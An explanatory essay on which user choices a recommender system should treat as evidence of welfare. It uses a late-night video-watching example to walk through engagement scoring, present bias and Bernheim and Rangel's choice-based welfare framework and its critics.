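# Which user choices a recommender system should treat as welfare-relevant when users are behaviourally biased

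## Why a recommender has to decide which choices count

A recommender system is software that picks, from a large stock of items, the few that a particular person sees next. Recommenders fill the feeds of social networks, the home pages of video and music services and the front pages of news aggregators. Usually the person has not typed a query, which *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) treats as the clearest difference from search. The system therefore needs some other sign of what the person wants. Platforms mostly use recorded behaviour, such as clicks, watch time, replies and session length, which the industry calls *engagement*. Welfare economics, which studies whether people are better or worse off, relied on behaviour long before feeds existed. Economists have since had to work out what to do about people whose choices conflict, and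 designers of recommenders have the same problem.

At four in the afternoon, a user of a video platform adds a fifty-minute documentary to their watchlist for the evening. At eleven they open the app, a run of short clips begins, and at one in the morning they are still watching. The next day they wish they had watched the documentary or stopped for the night. The system's designer has to decide which of these acts should train it. Adding the documentary was an *advance choice*, a choice about use that has not yet begun. Watching the clips was a series of *in-session choices*, made from options the recommender had just put on the screen. The regret is not a choice, though it may lead to one, such as a low rating or a time limit. If the clips last forty seconds each, two hours of them leave about 180 entries in the platform's records, compared with one for the watchlist and probably none for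 the regret. A designer who treats every entry alike has therefore decided to give the clips far more weight.

A recommender built on optimisation still needs something to optimise if it drops engagement, so its designers still have to decide which choices count. Stray and colleagues doubt that anyone can build such a system that avoids bad recommendations without also defining good ones.

### From one evening's viewing to the next recommendation

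Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced together the usual design from company posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. The platform first removes items that break its rules. A quick, rough model cuts what remains, possibly millions of items, to about 500 candidates. A slower model then predicts how likely the user is to like, comment on or share each candidate at that moment, and how long they will look at it. The platform multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results for each candidate and sorts the candidates by their totals. It then reshuffles them somewhat for variety and shows the user the top items. The platform records what it showed and what the user did, and engineers train later prediction models on that record, called the *log*.

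Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces an illustrative scoring formula from Thorburn and colleagues. Its engagement part is:

score = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time)

The full version also subtracts penalties for fake accounts, low-quality news and clickbait. In an invented example set at eleven at night, with viewing time in minutes, a clip has a 15% chance of a like, 2% of a comment, 3% of a share and a 90% chance that the user watches all forty seconds. It scores 0.15 + 0.06 + 0.30 + 2.40 = 2.91. The documentary has a 1% chance of a like and a 1% chance that the user plays all fifty minutes, which comes to half a minute of expected viewing. It scores 0.01 + 2.00 = 2.01, so the clip ranks first. The documentary's 1% reflects earlier late nights on which this user, and others with similar histories, watched clips, and tonight's log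 will tend to lower it further. Stopping for the night is not an item, so it has no score and is never ranked against the others, and it appears in the log only as the point where the entries end.

A current system works in much the same way. Documentation for the "For You" feed on the social network X (2026) lists fifteen predicted actions, including likes, replies, clicks and time spent on a post, and the final score is their weighted sum. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights, but the score has no term for a user waking up tired and annoyed with themselves.

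Engineers already accept that higher short-term engagement can be a bad sign. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) explains the reshuffling step by noting that a less varied feed may hold people's attention better in the short run but worsen their experience over time. The harm it mentions, however, is a loss of long-term engagement, so even this correction is judged by users' behaviour.

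### Revealed preference and the consistency it needs

Treating the clips people watch as the clips they want follows an old idea in economics called *revealed preference*. If someone picks x when y was also available, an analyst concludes that the person prefers x to y. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, distinguish two interpretations of this idea. On the first, people have objectives, and their choices are evidence of what those objectives are. On the second, "better for the person" simply means "what the person would choose", and any underlying objectives are irrelevant to judging welfare. The difference matters when choices conflict, because only the first interpretation allows an analyst to say that a given choice was misleading evidence.

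In *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions*, Sgarro and Ramachandran (2025) say engagement metrics assume that users want to spend the time they spend on videos and that what users want is best for them. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, trace the design of recommenders to neoclassical welfare economics. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, criticise most research on recommenders for lacking an explicit theory of which preferences matter for welfare.

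The inference only works if choices are consistent. Economists call the minimum requirement the weak axiom of revealed preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference* states that if someone chooses x when y is available, they never choose y and not x from any set containing both. Without this axiom, the analyst would have to record that the person strictly prefers x to y and also y to x. A stronger axiom also rules out cycles across a chain of choices, so someone who picks the documentary over clips, and clips over stopping, may not then pick stopping over the documentary. The weak axiom already rules out this cycle when there are three options and a record of the choice from every possible menu. No platform has such a record for its whole catalogue, so the analyst of real data needs the stronger axiom.

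The user breaks even the weak axiom. In the afternoon, they chose the documentary for that evening over the clips and an early night. At eleven, with the same three options, they chose the clips. A *choice situation* is a set of options together with the conditions under which someone picks from it. Here the options stayed the same but the hour changed. Bernheim and Rangel call a condition like the hour *ancillary*, meaning that it can change the choice but is not part of what the person gets. An analyst could restore consistency by writing the hour into the options, so that "clips chosen at eleven" and "clips chosen at four" become different options. But if the analyst did this for every condition, each option would appear in exactly one situation, and no choice would be a guide to any other.

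Choices can still be useful evidence of welfare. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues found that personalised rankings gave consumers substantial but uneven gains over a uniform list of bestsellers. They measured these gains as consumer surplus, which economists usually estimate from choices, so the result is good evidence about welfare only where those choices were a fair guide to it.

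### Three premises, and the biases that break them

Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, state what standard welfare economics assumes about people:

1. Each person is the best judge of their own well-being.
2. One coherent and stable set of preferences governs those judgements.
3. Preferences determine choices: when people choose, they go for what they judge to be of most benefit to them.

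Some critics dispute the premise about judgement by saying that people judge badly. Others point out that irrelevant circumstances affect what people choose. This challenges either the stability of preferences or their link to choice, and it is often hard to tell which.

Present bias is the best-known case. A present-biased person gives extra weight to immediate rewards, so that a choice made now differs from one made in advance. The usual formula, which *Temptation* (2024) credits to the economist David Laibson, values a course of action as

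U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

where u₀ is the payoff now, u₁ the payoff one period later, and so on. The factor δ is ordinary patience and shrinks each payoff a little more the further off it lies. The factor β hits everything that is not immediate, all at once; below 1, it is present bias. Let δ be 1 and β be 0.5, and give the three options some made-up payoffs for tonight and tomorrow.

| Option | Tonight | Tomorrow | Value at 4 p.m. | Value at 11 p.m. |
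|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 4 | 3 | 0.5 × (4 + 3) = 3.5 | 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5 |
| Clips | 10 | −8 | 0.5 × (10 − 8) = 1 | 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 6 |
| Stopping | 0 | 5 | 0.5 × (0 + 5) = 2.5 | 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 |

At four o'clock both payoffs lie in the future, so β shrinks them equally, and the user ranks the documentary first and the clips last. At eleven the pleasure of the clips is immediate and β discounts only the bad morning, so the user ranks the clips first, even though no payoff has changed. With these numbers, the user abandons the plan for any β below 6/11, or about 0.55.

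Either premise may have failed. The user may have one set of preferences in the afternoon and another at night, so there is no single stable set. Or the afternoon ranking may be what they really prefer and the choice at eleven at night departs from it, in which case preferences no longer determine choices. People who talk of weakness of will assume the second explanation. Bernheim and Taubinsky object that the user may equally embrace the aim they act on at eleven.

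The timing of a choice can affect it for reasons other than present bias. Bernheim and Taubinsky describe a man ordering lunch for a meeting a week away. His choice between a sandwich and a salad may depend on whether he orders at one o'clock, just after eating, or at four, when he is hungry. His hunger when ordering can explain the difference, but the present-bias parameter β cannot, because lunch is a week away in both cases.

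Misprediction is a wrong forecast of what an option will lead to or of what one will later do. The user who opens the app for ten minutes and expects to feel fine in the morning has made both errors, which weakens the premise about judgement. Economists have defined the error precisely for present bias. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) contrasts sophisticated agents, who plan with their future bias in mind, with naive ones, who are biased today but expect not to be later. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2021) quantifies the difference by adding a second factor, the β that the person believes they have. Even a small error can matter in the example. A user whose β is 0.5 but who believes it is 0.6 expects to value the documentary at 5.8 tonight and the clips at 5.2, so they foresee no problem and set no time limit.

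An inattentive user overlooks an option or a consequence that they could have noticed. For example, the next clip fills the screen while the documentary sits in a watchlist two taps away, and full-screen mode hides the clock. The user's preferences may be stable, and they pick the best of the options they notice, but their choices no longer reflect those preferences. If they overlook how the clips affect their sleep, their judgement is also in doubt.

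A default effect is a tendency to end up with whatever happens if one does nothing. With autoplay on, the next clip starts unless the user acts, and with autoplay off, it starts only if they do. The user can watch another clip or stop under either setting. If they watch until one o'clock with autoplay on but stop at half past eleven with it off, they may have a settled preference that one of the settings obscures, or they may have no settled preference at all. Bernheim and Taubinsky take seriously the possibility that people often form a preference only when they have to make a choice. If so, the assumption that people have a stable set of preferences has to be dropped.

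### Three accounts of being better off

So far "better off" has meant getting what one prefers. Bernheim and Taubinsky borrow three accounts of well-being from philosophy. The preference account holds that a life goes well to the extent that the person's preferences are satisfied. The hedonic account counts only pleasure and the absence of pain, so the evening's value is the fun of the clips minus the misery of the morning, whatever the user had wanted. Objective accounts hold that some things, such as health or knowledge, are good for a person whether or not they want them, so an early night might be better for the user on those grounds alone. Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018), in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, present the same dispute as a fictional meeting at a technology company, where the executives cannot agree on a metric.

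Economists work mostly within the preference account, including when they develop methods for biased choosers. They use these methods to decide which of the user's own choices between documentaries and clips to trust, without judging for themselves which is more worthwhile.

A recommender has to decide which choices count even when its users are awake, adult and free to close the app, and nobody has forced or deceived them. Brown recalls Amartya Sen's argument from the 1970s that behaviour alone does not show what a person prefers. Someone watching a smoker light up cannot tell whether the smoker is enjoying a well-earned reward or feels ashamed of having bought another pack. Brown's own example is a user who skips one video and stays twelve seconds on the next. The log entry is the same whether they like such videos and want more, were drawn in by something they consider a waste of time,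 watched out of hatred, or were interrupted by their spouse. Long viewing times are ambiguous too. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a deliberate part of the mind that decides whether to start an item and an impulsive part that decides how long to continue. In that model, someone can spend an hour on an item that was worth no more to them than one they left after a minute.

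Regret doesn't settle which choice should count. The ethicist in Lyngs and colleagues' dialogue points out that a person who regrets what they did might have regretted the alternative more. Bernheim and Rangel describe two positions that fit the same record of choices. Some people would follow the choice made in advance, because distance protects the person from whatever causes lapses of self-control. Others would follow the choice made in the moment, because they think people over-intellectualise a reward from a distance and only properly appreciate it when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that choice patterns alone cannot decide between these positions. A designer who wants to discard either the plan or the clips therefore needs a reason from outside the record of choices. Without one, the designer should keep both choices and see how much can still be said about the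 user's welfare when they conflict.

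## Ranking options by choices that never conflict

Bernheim and Rangel propose keeping conflicting choices and ranking two options only where the choices agree. If a person never picks y when x is available, x counts as better for them. If they sometimes pick x and sometimes pick y when both are available, the pair stays unranked. Because this method defines welfare by choice alone, it doesn't require a theory of what the user in the example really wants at eleven at night.

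Bernheim (2008) argues in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that if someone keeps choosing A over B, and nobody can get them to choose B without misleading, confusing or coercing them, they are probably better off with A. Bernheim grants that this presumption rests largely on introspection, because nobody can measure well-being directly. Some libertarians don't need the presumption, since they think people should get what they choose simply because they chose it.

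### Menus, conditions and the choice rule

Bernheim and Rangel write a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the menu of options open to the person given the information they have, and d is the ancillary condition. The choice rule C gives the options the person would be willing to choose in each situation. The full domain, G*, contains every situation that the analyst's theory of behaviour covers, whether or not the person has ever faced it. C therefore includes far more choices than a platform's log, and the analyst has to infer the rest from experiments or a predictive model. The welfare-relevant domain, G, contains the situations in G* whose choices may guide judgements about welfare.

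The framework assumes that every finite menu occurs in G under at least one condition, and that the person always picks something. Stopping for the night counts as a pick if it is on the menu. The framework does not require the picks to be consistent. The person may pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, or change their pick when the menu gains an option they would never take.

In the running example the options are the documentary (f, for film), the run of clips (c) and stopping for the night (s). The user ranks them differently under three conditions:

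- deciding that afternoon: f > s > c
- at night, on a static page that shows the options and waits: f > c > s
- at night, with autoplay on: c > f > s

The user picks the highest-ranked option available from any menu. Autoplay was on that night, but the same user would have started the documentary on a static page.

### Telling an option from a condition

Bernheim and Rangel suggest a test for deciding which features belong to the option and which are conditions of the choice. A feature belongs to the option if it would still mean the same when a planner chose on the person's behalf. Colour passes this test because a red car is red whoever chooses it, so a planner who has to give someone a red or a green car can sensibly ask which one the person would choose.

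The time of choice fails the test. Suppose the analyst describes the option as "clips, chosen by the user at eleven". The planner can only supply "clips, chosen by the planner at eleven", and none of the user's own choices were about that option. To learn anything from the user's choices, the analyst has to leave the time of choice out of the option and treat it as a condition under which the choice is made. If the analyst instead kept the time but dropped the words "by the user", the planner would have to follow whatever the user would pick at the hour when the planner decides. A platform that fixed tonight's page at four would then have to show the documentary, and one that fixed it at eleven would have to show clips. Bernheim and Rangel point out that no existing work on time-inconsistency adopts such a standard.

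Some features can be both a condition of the choice and part of an option. In Bernheim's example, hunger when ordering a meal is a condition, but hunger when eating it is part of the option, because a full description of the meal includes how hungry the person will be when they get it.

Autoplay also has two parts. The rule that the next clip starts unless the user acts is part of how the user decides, and it has no meaning if a planner picks the evening's viewing. The unbroken flow between clips is part of what the user experiences, and a planner could provide the clips with or without pauses. For a user who enjoys the flow for its own sake, these are two different options, and preferring one to the other involves no conflict. The running example assumes that the user doesn't care about pauses, so autoplay is purely a condition under which the user chooses.

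Many platforms also let users turn autoplay off. Under Bernheim's rule, when people can choose the condition in which they decide, the analyst should treat the whole two-step decision as the condition. For a user who knows about the setting, the condition is deciding whether to turn autoplay off and then picking something to watch.

The test will not settle every case. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, independently developed nearly the same set-up. They call an ancillary condition a "frame" and warn against putting too much into it. In their example, a matchmaker picks a man for a particular woman. Matching the same man with a different woman is plainly a different outcome, even though one could formally treat the woman as the frame. *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* goes further and argues that frames matter for welfare even though the person cannot control them at the moment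 of choice. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will draw the line between options and ancillary conditions in different places. Their method works wherever the line is drawn, and when two analysts reach different verdicts, they can use it to tell whether that is because they drew the line differently.

### The unambiguous choice relation

With options and conditions separated, the definition is short:

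x P* y if, for every (X, d) in G where both x and y are in X, the person never picks y.

Bernheim and Rangel say in that case that x is "unambiguously chosen" over y. They also define a weaker relation, x R′ y, meaning that x is "no worse than" y. It holds if, whenever both are available, the person is willing to pick y only when they are also willing to pick x. If someone is always willing to pick exactly one of the available options, the two relations agree on any two different options. The relations differ for someone who would happily watch either of two clips of the same goal. Each clip is then no worse than the other, and neither is unambiguously chosen.

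An option is a *welfare optimum* in a menu if nothing else in the menu is unambiguously chosen over it. (Bernheim and Rangel call this a weak optimum, and define a strict version for cases with ties.) The results for the video platform's user depend on which conditions the analyst includes in G.

| Conditions kept in G | f and s | f and c | c and s | Optima among all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
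| All three | f P* s | unranked | unranked | f, c |
| Afternoon and static page | f P* s | f P* c | unranked | f |
| Afternoon only | f P* s | f P* c | s P* c | f |
| Night only, both pages | f P* s | unranked | c P* s | f, c |

When choices made under every condition count, the only firm ranking is that the documentary is better than stopping. The documentary and the clips are both optima, so a designer has no grounds for saying that the user who watched clips until one o'clock should have chosen another option on the menu. Stopping is not an optimum, because this user never stops when the documentary is available. If the platform removes the documentary, stopping becomes an optimum again alongside the clips, because the user chooses differently between those two in the afternoon and at night.

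Leaving out autoplay ranks the documentary above the clips but still doesn't rank the clips against stopping. Ranking those two requires leaving out either the afternoon or the night as well. In general, P* becomes finer as G shrinks, ranking more pairs while keeping its existing rankings, provided the smaller G still contains every menu under some condition. This happens because a person is more likely never to pick y across a few situations than across many. But a finer ranking is no more likely to be right. Keeping only the afternoon gives s P* c, while keeping only the night gives c P* s. The definition of P* allows both, so the reasons for leaving a situation out have to come from outside it.

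The table also bears on whether a platform should change a default. Suppose the platform turns autoplay off and the user switches from the clips to the documentary. If both settings are in G, the user picked each option while the other was available, so neither is unambiguously chosen over the other. Bernheim and Rangel prove the general result in terms of money. They define one payment above which the person unambiguously chooses the new outcome over the old, and another below which the person unambiguously chooses the old over the new. When only the condition changes, zero always lies between the two payments or equals one of them. A designer who counts choices made under both settings therefore cannot defend either setting as better for the user.

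### Three theorems

A welfare ranking with cycles would be useless, because a designer could make a series of apparent improvements to the user's evening and end up where they started. Theorem 1 rules this out. If x₁ R′ x₂, x₂ R′ x₃ and so on up to x_N, and at least one of these steps is also a P* step, then x_N R′ x₁ is false. In particular, P* has no cycles.

To prove this, suppose there were such a loop, and put all its options on one menu. That menu is finite, so it occurs in G. One step of the loop is a P* step, say x₁ P* x₂, so the person never picks x₂ from this menu. Since x₂ R′ x₃, they would pick x₃ only if they were also willing to pick x₂, so they never pick x₃ either. Repeating this argument around the loop rules out every option, including x₁. The person then picks nothing, which contradicts the second assumption. If G doesn't include the menu that holds the whole loop, this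 proof fails and cycles can occur.

P* does not have to be transitive. Suppose someone picks a over b, b over c and c over a when offered pairs, but picks a when offered all three. Then a P* b and b P* c hold, but a and c are unranked, because the person picks c when offered only those two and a when offered all three. Both a and c are therefore optima in the pair {a, c}, although the person always picks c from it.

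That last result looks odd, but Bernheim and Rangel defend it with an example loosely based on an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper. A shopper picks strawberry jam whenever there is one other flavour on offer, and buys nothing when there are thirty. One could argue that buying nothing is best from the large display because the shopper chose it, or that strawberry is best because it beat everything else in easier choices. The shopper's choices support both views, so the framework treats both options as optimal.

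A ranking overrules a choice if it places an available option above the one the person picked. By Theorem 2, P* is the finest ranking that never overrules a choice in G, which is the reason to use it rather than another relation. If another ranking puts x above y where P* does not, then in some situation in G the person picked y when x was available, and that ranking overrules the pick. Coarser rankings, such as one that leaves every pair unranked, also overrule no choices, but they omit comparisons on which all the person's choices agree. If a single ranking can explain the choices, P* is such a ranking, and the method gives the same answer as standard welfare economics.

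One could also skip the ranking and call an option best if the person would pick it under some condition. Bernheim and Rangel reject this approach because it cannot compare two options the person never picks. A recommender that has to order 500 candidates constantly needs such comparisons.

Any option a person chooses in G is an optimum within its menu, so a designer who includes the late-night clips in G accepts that nothing else on that menu was clearly better. Bernheim and Rangel extend this to markets. If G includes every choice and firms maximise profits, then in a competitive equilibrium no feasible alternative is unambiguously better for every consumer, however biased they are. Ordinary market failures can still undermine this result, but anyone who thinks an otherwise well-functioning market serves biased customers badly must first exclude some of their choices from G.

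Theorem 3 connects P* to an older idea that treats a person with conflicting choices as a group of "selves" and counts an option as better only if every self prefers it. The two criteria coincide if every menu in G occurs under every condition and the person's choices under each condition follow one consistent ranking. If all the selves put x above y, no self ever picks y when x is available, so x P* y. Conversely, if x P* y, then under each condition the person picks x from the pair {x, y}, so every self prefers x. This result doesn't require the selves to exist literally. The running example meets both requirements, and its three rankings agree only that the documentary is better than stopping.

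Choices spread over several days do not meet the first requirement, because nobody can decide on Tuesday what to watch on Monday. Bernheim and Rangel therefore work out P* separately for a present-biased person who foresees their own later choices. They treat the whole sequence of decisions as the condition and count every possible sequence. For plans whose payoffs never fall below zero, x P* y holds exactly when W(x) > U(y). U is the present-bias formula from before, and

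W = u₀ + βδu₁ + (βδ)²u₂ + …

U applies β only once, but W applies it again for each additional period of waiting, so x must score higher than y under a much steeper discount.

Under this test, one plan can be better than another every evening and still not be unambiguously chosen over it. For example, let β be 0.5 and δ be 1, and compare a plan worth 4 on each of three evenings with a plan worth 3.8 on each. The better plan has W = 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, which is less than the worse plan's U = 3.8 + 0.5 × 7.6 = 7.6.

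The reason is that someone could arrange the decisions so that the person takes the worse plan. Suppose that on the first evening they can either lock in the worse plan or start the better one with an option to trade its last two evenings for 6.2 on the second and nothing on the third. On the second evening they would make the trade, since 6.2 beats 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. Because they foresee this on the first evening, they value starting the better plan at only 4 + 0.5 × 6.2 = 7.1, and so lock in the worse plan, which they value at 7.6. Bernheim comments that anyone who finds this verdict uncomfortable has already judged that such a sequence of decisions should not count, and ought to say so by removing it from G.

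### Does P* rank too little?

Critics think results like this one show that P* leaves too many options unranked. Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, object that P* is typically coarse and becomes coarser as the data grow, because each new ranking a person displays can break an agreement but never create one. This is a serious problem for a platform with years of logs. Bernheim and Rangel concede that if G contained every conceivable situation, choice might become almost useless as a guide. They suggest that an analyst at that scale would have to remove situations that confuse or manipulate people.

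Salant and Rubinstein's examples closely resemble what recommenders do. One person sees options in a list and takes the first that is good enough. Every good-enough option gets picked under some ordering of the list, so P* ranks none of them against each other. Yet a planner who controlled the order, as a recommender does, would want to put the better ones first. Another person picks the option with the highest value of (number of advertisements) × (worth to them). If the documentary is worth 3 and a clip is worth 1, this person picks the clip when it has four advertisements and the documentary has one. Enough advertising can make any option win, so P* doesn't rank any of the options.

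Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, argue for starting from a model of how the person chooses. They say the analyst needs a "way to disrespect choice" (quoted in Ferreira, *Which choices merit deference*). Rubinstein and Salant show how such a model can rank options that P* leaves unranked. They assume that the person has one true ranking and that some known process distorts it. Suppose someone goes through a, b and c in alphabetical order and takes the first that is good enough, or the best of the three if none is. On Mondays they choose c over a, and on Fridays a over c. P* cannot rank the two, but the model implies that c is better than a. When the person passes over a and takes c on Mondays, either only c is good enough, or none of the three is and c is the best. On Fridays their standards are lower, and they take a because it is good enough and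 comes first.

Rubinstein and Salant also model a website that highlights some of its options. Highlighting makes an option seem better to the user, so choosing a highlighted option is weak evidence that the user prefers it. But if the user ranks an option that isn't highlighted above another, the user truly prefers it. If autoplay counts as highlighting the clips, the two night-time rankings fit a single true ranking, f > c > s, and the analyst cannot tell from the user's choice of the clips under autoplay whether they are better than the documentary.

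However, no single ranking fits both the afternoon and night choices. With nothing highlighted, the user chooses stopping over the clips in the afternoon, but the clips over stopping on the static page at night. The analyst has to add a second distortion for the time of day and decide which of the two choices it distorts. The analyst can therefore use the model to rank the documentary against the clips, but ranking the clips against stopping requires the same outside judgement that P* required.

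The main reply to the complaint is that P* leaves a pair unranked because the person's choices about that pair conflict. Bernheim and Rangel support this by proving that P* approaches the standard ranking as choices approach those of a consistent person. Suppose a user's chosen viewing time varies from 40 to 60 minutes depending on the default session length, and under each default they prefer times closer to the one they would choose. Then every length from 40 to 60 minutes is an optimum, while P* ranks 40 minutes above 30 and 60 above 90. If better design narrowed the range of chosen times to between 49 and 51 minutes, only lengths in that range would be optima. Small inconsistencies therefore make the ranking only slightly less precise, and an analyst can adopt the method before anyone knows how large the inconsistencies are.

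For choices with long horizons, though, P* is useful only if the inconsistency is very small. Suppose a present-biased person has daily periods, a β of 0.95 and a δ of 1. U gives a payoff thirty days away a weight of 0.95, while W gives it 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21. Because these weights differ so much, P* leaves many plans unranked even though the bias is mild. Bernheim and Rangel say that in such a case the criterion may be useful only for short-term problems such as procrastination. A recommender system could therefore apply it to one evening's viewing, but probably not to a habit built up over a year.

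Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, tested how often real choices conflict, using two sets of data. In a lab experiment, 102 students chose among payment plans, and 53% chose inconsistently. The other data covered ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 people living alone, all of whom were inconsistent. Bouacida and Martin counted every choice as welfare-relevant, which is the hardest test for P*. For the inconsistent choosers, P* still narrowed each menu to an average of only 1.32 options in the lab and 1.31 in the grocery data.

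They also scored P* on an index that rewards correct predictions and penalises vague ones. It scored 0.46 out of a possible 0.58 in the lab, where small menus lowered the maximum, and 0.95 out of a possible 0.96 for groceries. An earlier draft of *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* reports that P* would give no clear guidance for most hypothetical patterns of choice, so people's actual choices are evidently less inconsistent than they could have been.

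This is good evidence against the claim that P* is generally too coarse to be useful, but it is weaker evidence about feeds. Shops do not rearrange their shelves for each customer every few seconds, and the students did not choose their payment plans late at night with autoplay running. A platform that varies its screens more should expect more conflicting choices in its data.

A model can fit someone's choices and still reveal very little about what is good for them. In *On the Welfare (Ir)Relevance of Two-Stage Models*, Freer and Nosratabadi (2024) tested four prominent models in which a person draws up a shortlist and then picks their favourite from it. They measured how many of 45 possible comparisons each model could recover from experimental choices. The standard theory of consistent choice recovered 28 on average, or 63%, while the best of the four models recovered about one, or 2%.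 When choices are consistent, these models reveal no preferences, because the shortlist may have held only the option the person picked. When Freer and Nosratabadi added the assumption that people always consider at least two options, the share rose to about 20%. They did not measure P* on the same data, so the figures do not show that it would have done better.

More data will not always help. According to *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026), several models of this kind leave more than one possible account of the person even when the analyst knows their choice from every menu. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025), however, shows that a model in which attention depends on price can recover welfare from ordinary purchases if prices vary. Most feeds charge nothing per item, so their designers would need variation in some other feature.

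Sometimes a model and P* contradict each other outright. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who reports two rankings of four options, c > b > a > d and d > b > a > c. Both put b above a, so by P* b is better. Suppose, though, that anyone who reverses a pair also reverses everything that truly lies between the two. The reports disagree about c and d, so one of them must have that pair reversed. The only true rankings that could have produced both reports are c > a > b > d and d > a > b > c, and both put a above b.

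The example is contrived, but *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* (2022) notes that P* can also clash with a standard model of limited attention. A user who never notices the documentary while clips are on the screen will never pick it over them, so c P* f holds however much the user would have enjoyed the documentary.

Bernheim answers that the evidence needed to establish such a model would also justify changing G. An analyst who knew that someone chose well between two options but settled for "good enough" among three or more could restrict G to pairs, and P* would then reflect the person's real preferences. If the analyst could show that the user had not noticed the documentary, they would have a reason to drop those situations, and the verdict in favour of the clips would no longer hold.

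## Grounds for leaving a choice out of the welfare standard

The least disputed reason for leaving a choice out of G, the welfare-relevant domain, is that the person failed to notice an option. Bernheim and Rangel recommend excluding such choices. They consider four other grounds with varying degrees of doubt: the choice breaks an otherwise coherent pattern, it was complicated, it is unusual for the person, or the person wants a different choice to count instead.

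### Choosing from the wrong menu

Bernheim and Rangel would drop a choice situation from G if the menu is X but the person believes it is Y. The person may have paid attention to only a few of the options, failed to remember what an option leads to, forecast the consequences wrongly, or learned less from experience than the information allowed. So the error can concern what the options are like as well as how many there are. For example, a user who thinks the clips will last ten minutes is choosing from a menu that contains a ten-minute run of clips, which the app does not offer.

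In the running example, suppose that under autoplay the user has forgotten the documentary and is aware of only two options, watching the clips and stopping. Picking the clips is then no evidence that the user prefers them to the documentary. The analyst leaves out the choice made under autoplay and keeps the ranking found without autoplay, in which the documentary comes first.

An analyst who knew exactly what the user perceived could go further and treat the pick as a choice of clips over stopping. Bernheim and Rangel suspect that this is usually beyond economics, neuroscience and psychology. If the user who forgot the documentary also wrongly expected to stop after ten minutes, an analyst who had found only the first error would misread the choice.

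Evidence of misperception has to come from outside the choices. A person might pick x when they hear the options described, and y when part of the description is in writing. The two choices alone give the analyst no reason to favour x or y. But if the room was dark, or an eye doctor certifies that the person is blind, the analyst has good reason to rely on the choice of x. Simpler evidence is often enough, such as the person's own statement that they overlooked something, or a test showing that they didn't know a crucial fact.

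This evidence can justify excluding a choice but cannot replace it. The ranking must still come from the remaining choices, and it must respect any comparison on which all the person's choices agree. Bernheim (2016) gives the reason: someone choosing for themselves weighs everything they care about, which is also what an adviser to a policymaker is trying to do for them. Someone answering a survey is trying to answer the question, and their answer depends on how they interpret the words. In Bernheim's example, Norma says at a party that she would be happier with wine but chooses soda because she has to drive home. An analyst who relied on her answer instead of her choice would give her wine. Bernheim does allow survey answers to be used to predict what someone would choose if they understood their options. For example, if people misjudge how a long commute will feel, commuters' reported satisfaction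 may help an analyst work out where they would have chosen to live.

Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice made in a suspect situation and contradicted by choices in situations that are not suspect. The standard example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Stepping out is sensible given their belief that it will take them to the opposite pavement, so the error lies in the belief. The same people contradict that choice when they look both ways, see a bus coming and wait.

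Bernheim and Rangel worked out the case of drug use in most detail. *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* (Bernheim and Rangel 2002) proposes that cues in the environment change how the brain represents a decision without changing the person's preferences. The model in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel 2004) has three premises: addicts often use drugs by mistake, experience makes them sensitive to cues that trigger the mistake, and they know this about themselves and try to manage it. Their biological argument is that repeated use of an addictive substance disrupts the dopamine system that learns which cues predict rewards, so that cues linked to the drug produce an inflated forecast of the reward.

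An analyst who accepts this evidence excludes the choices an addict makes in the presence of such cues and keeps those made elsewhere, including commitments to stay away from the drug. The same person's drug use in other situations may still count. *From neuroscience to public policy* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2005) accordingly describes consumption of addictive substances as sometimes rational and sometimes a cue-triggered mistake. To exclude late-night viewing on this ground, the designer of a video app would need evidence that cues such as the app's icon and notification sound distort the user's forecasts. Bernheim and Taubinsky treat this mechanism as specific to addiction.

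This test is hard to apply because analysts must decide how wrong a person's picture of the menu has to be before a choice is suspect. Nobody forecasts an evening perfectly, so almost every choice would be suspect if any error counted, but a loose standard would let analysts drop whatever they dislike. Bernheim and Rangel loosen the test further by letting analysts call a situation "provisionally suspect" without hard evidence, if reasonable people would agree that it is a bad one for taking in information. As a safeguard, anyone who disagrees can put the situation back into the analysis and see what changes. In the running example, putting the autoplay situation back removes the ranking of the documentary over the clips and changes nothing else, so that ranking depends entirely on the evidence that the user misperceived the menu.

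### Coherence, simplicity and frequency

Under the coherence test, an analyst keeps sets of situations in which a person's choices satisfy the standard axioms and treats the remaining choices as anomalies. Bernheim and Rangel themselves object that any single choice is coherent on its own. In the running example, an analyst could keep any one of the user's three rankings and call the other two anomalies.

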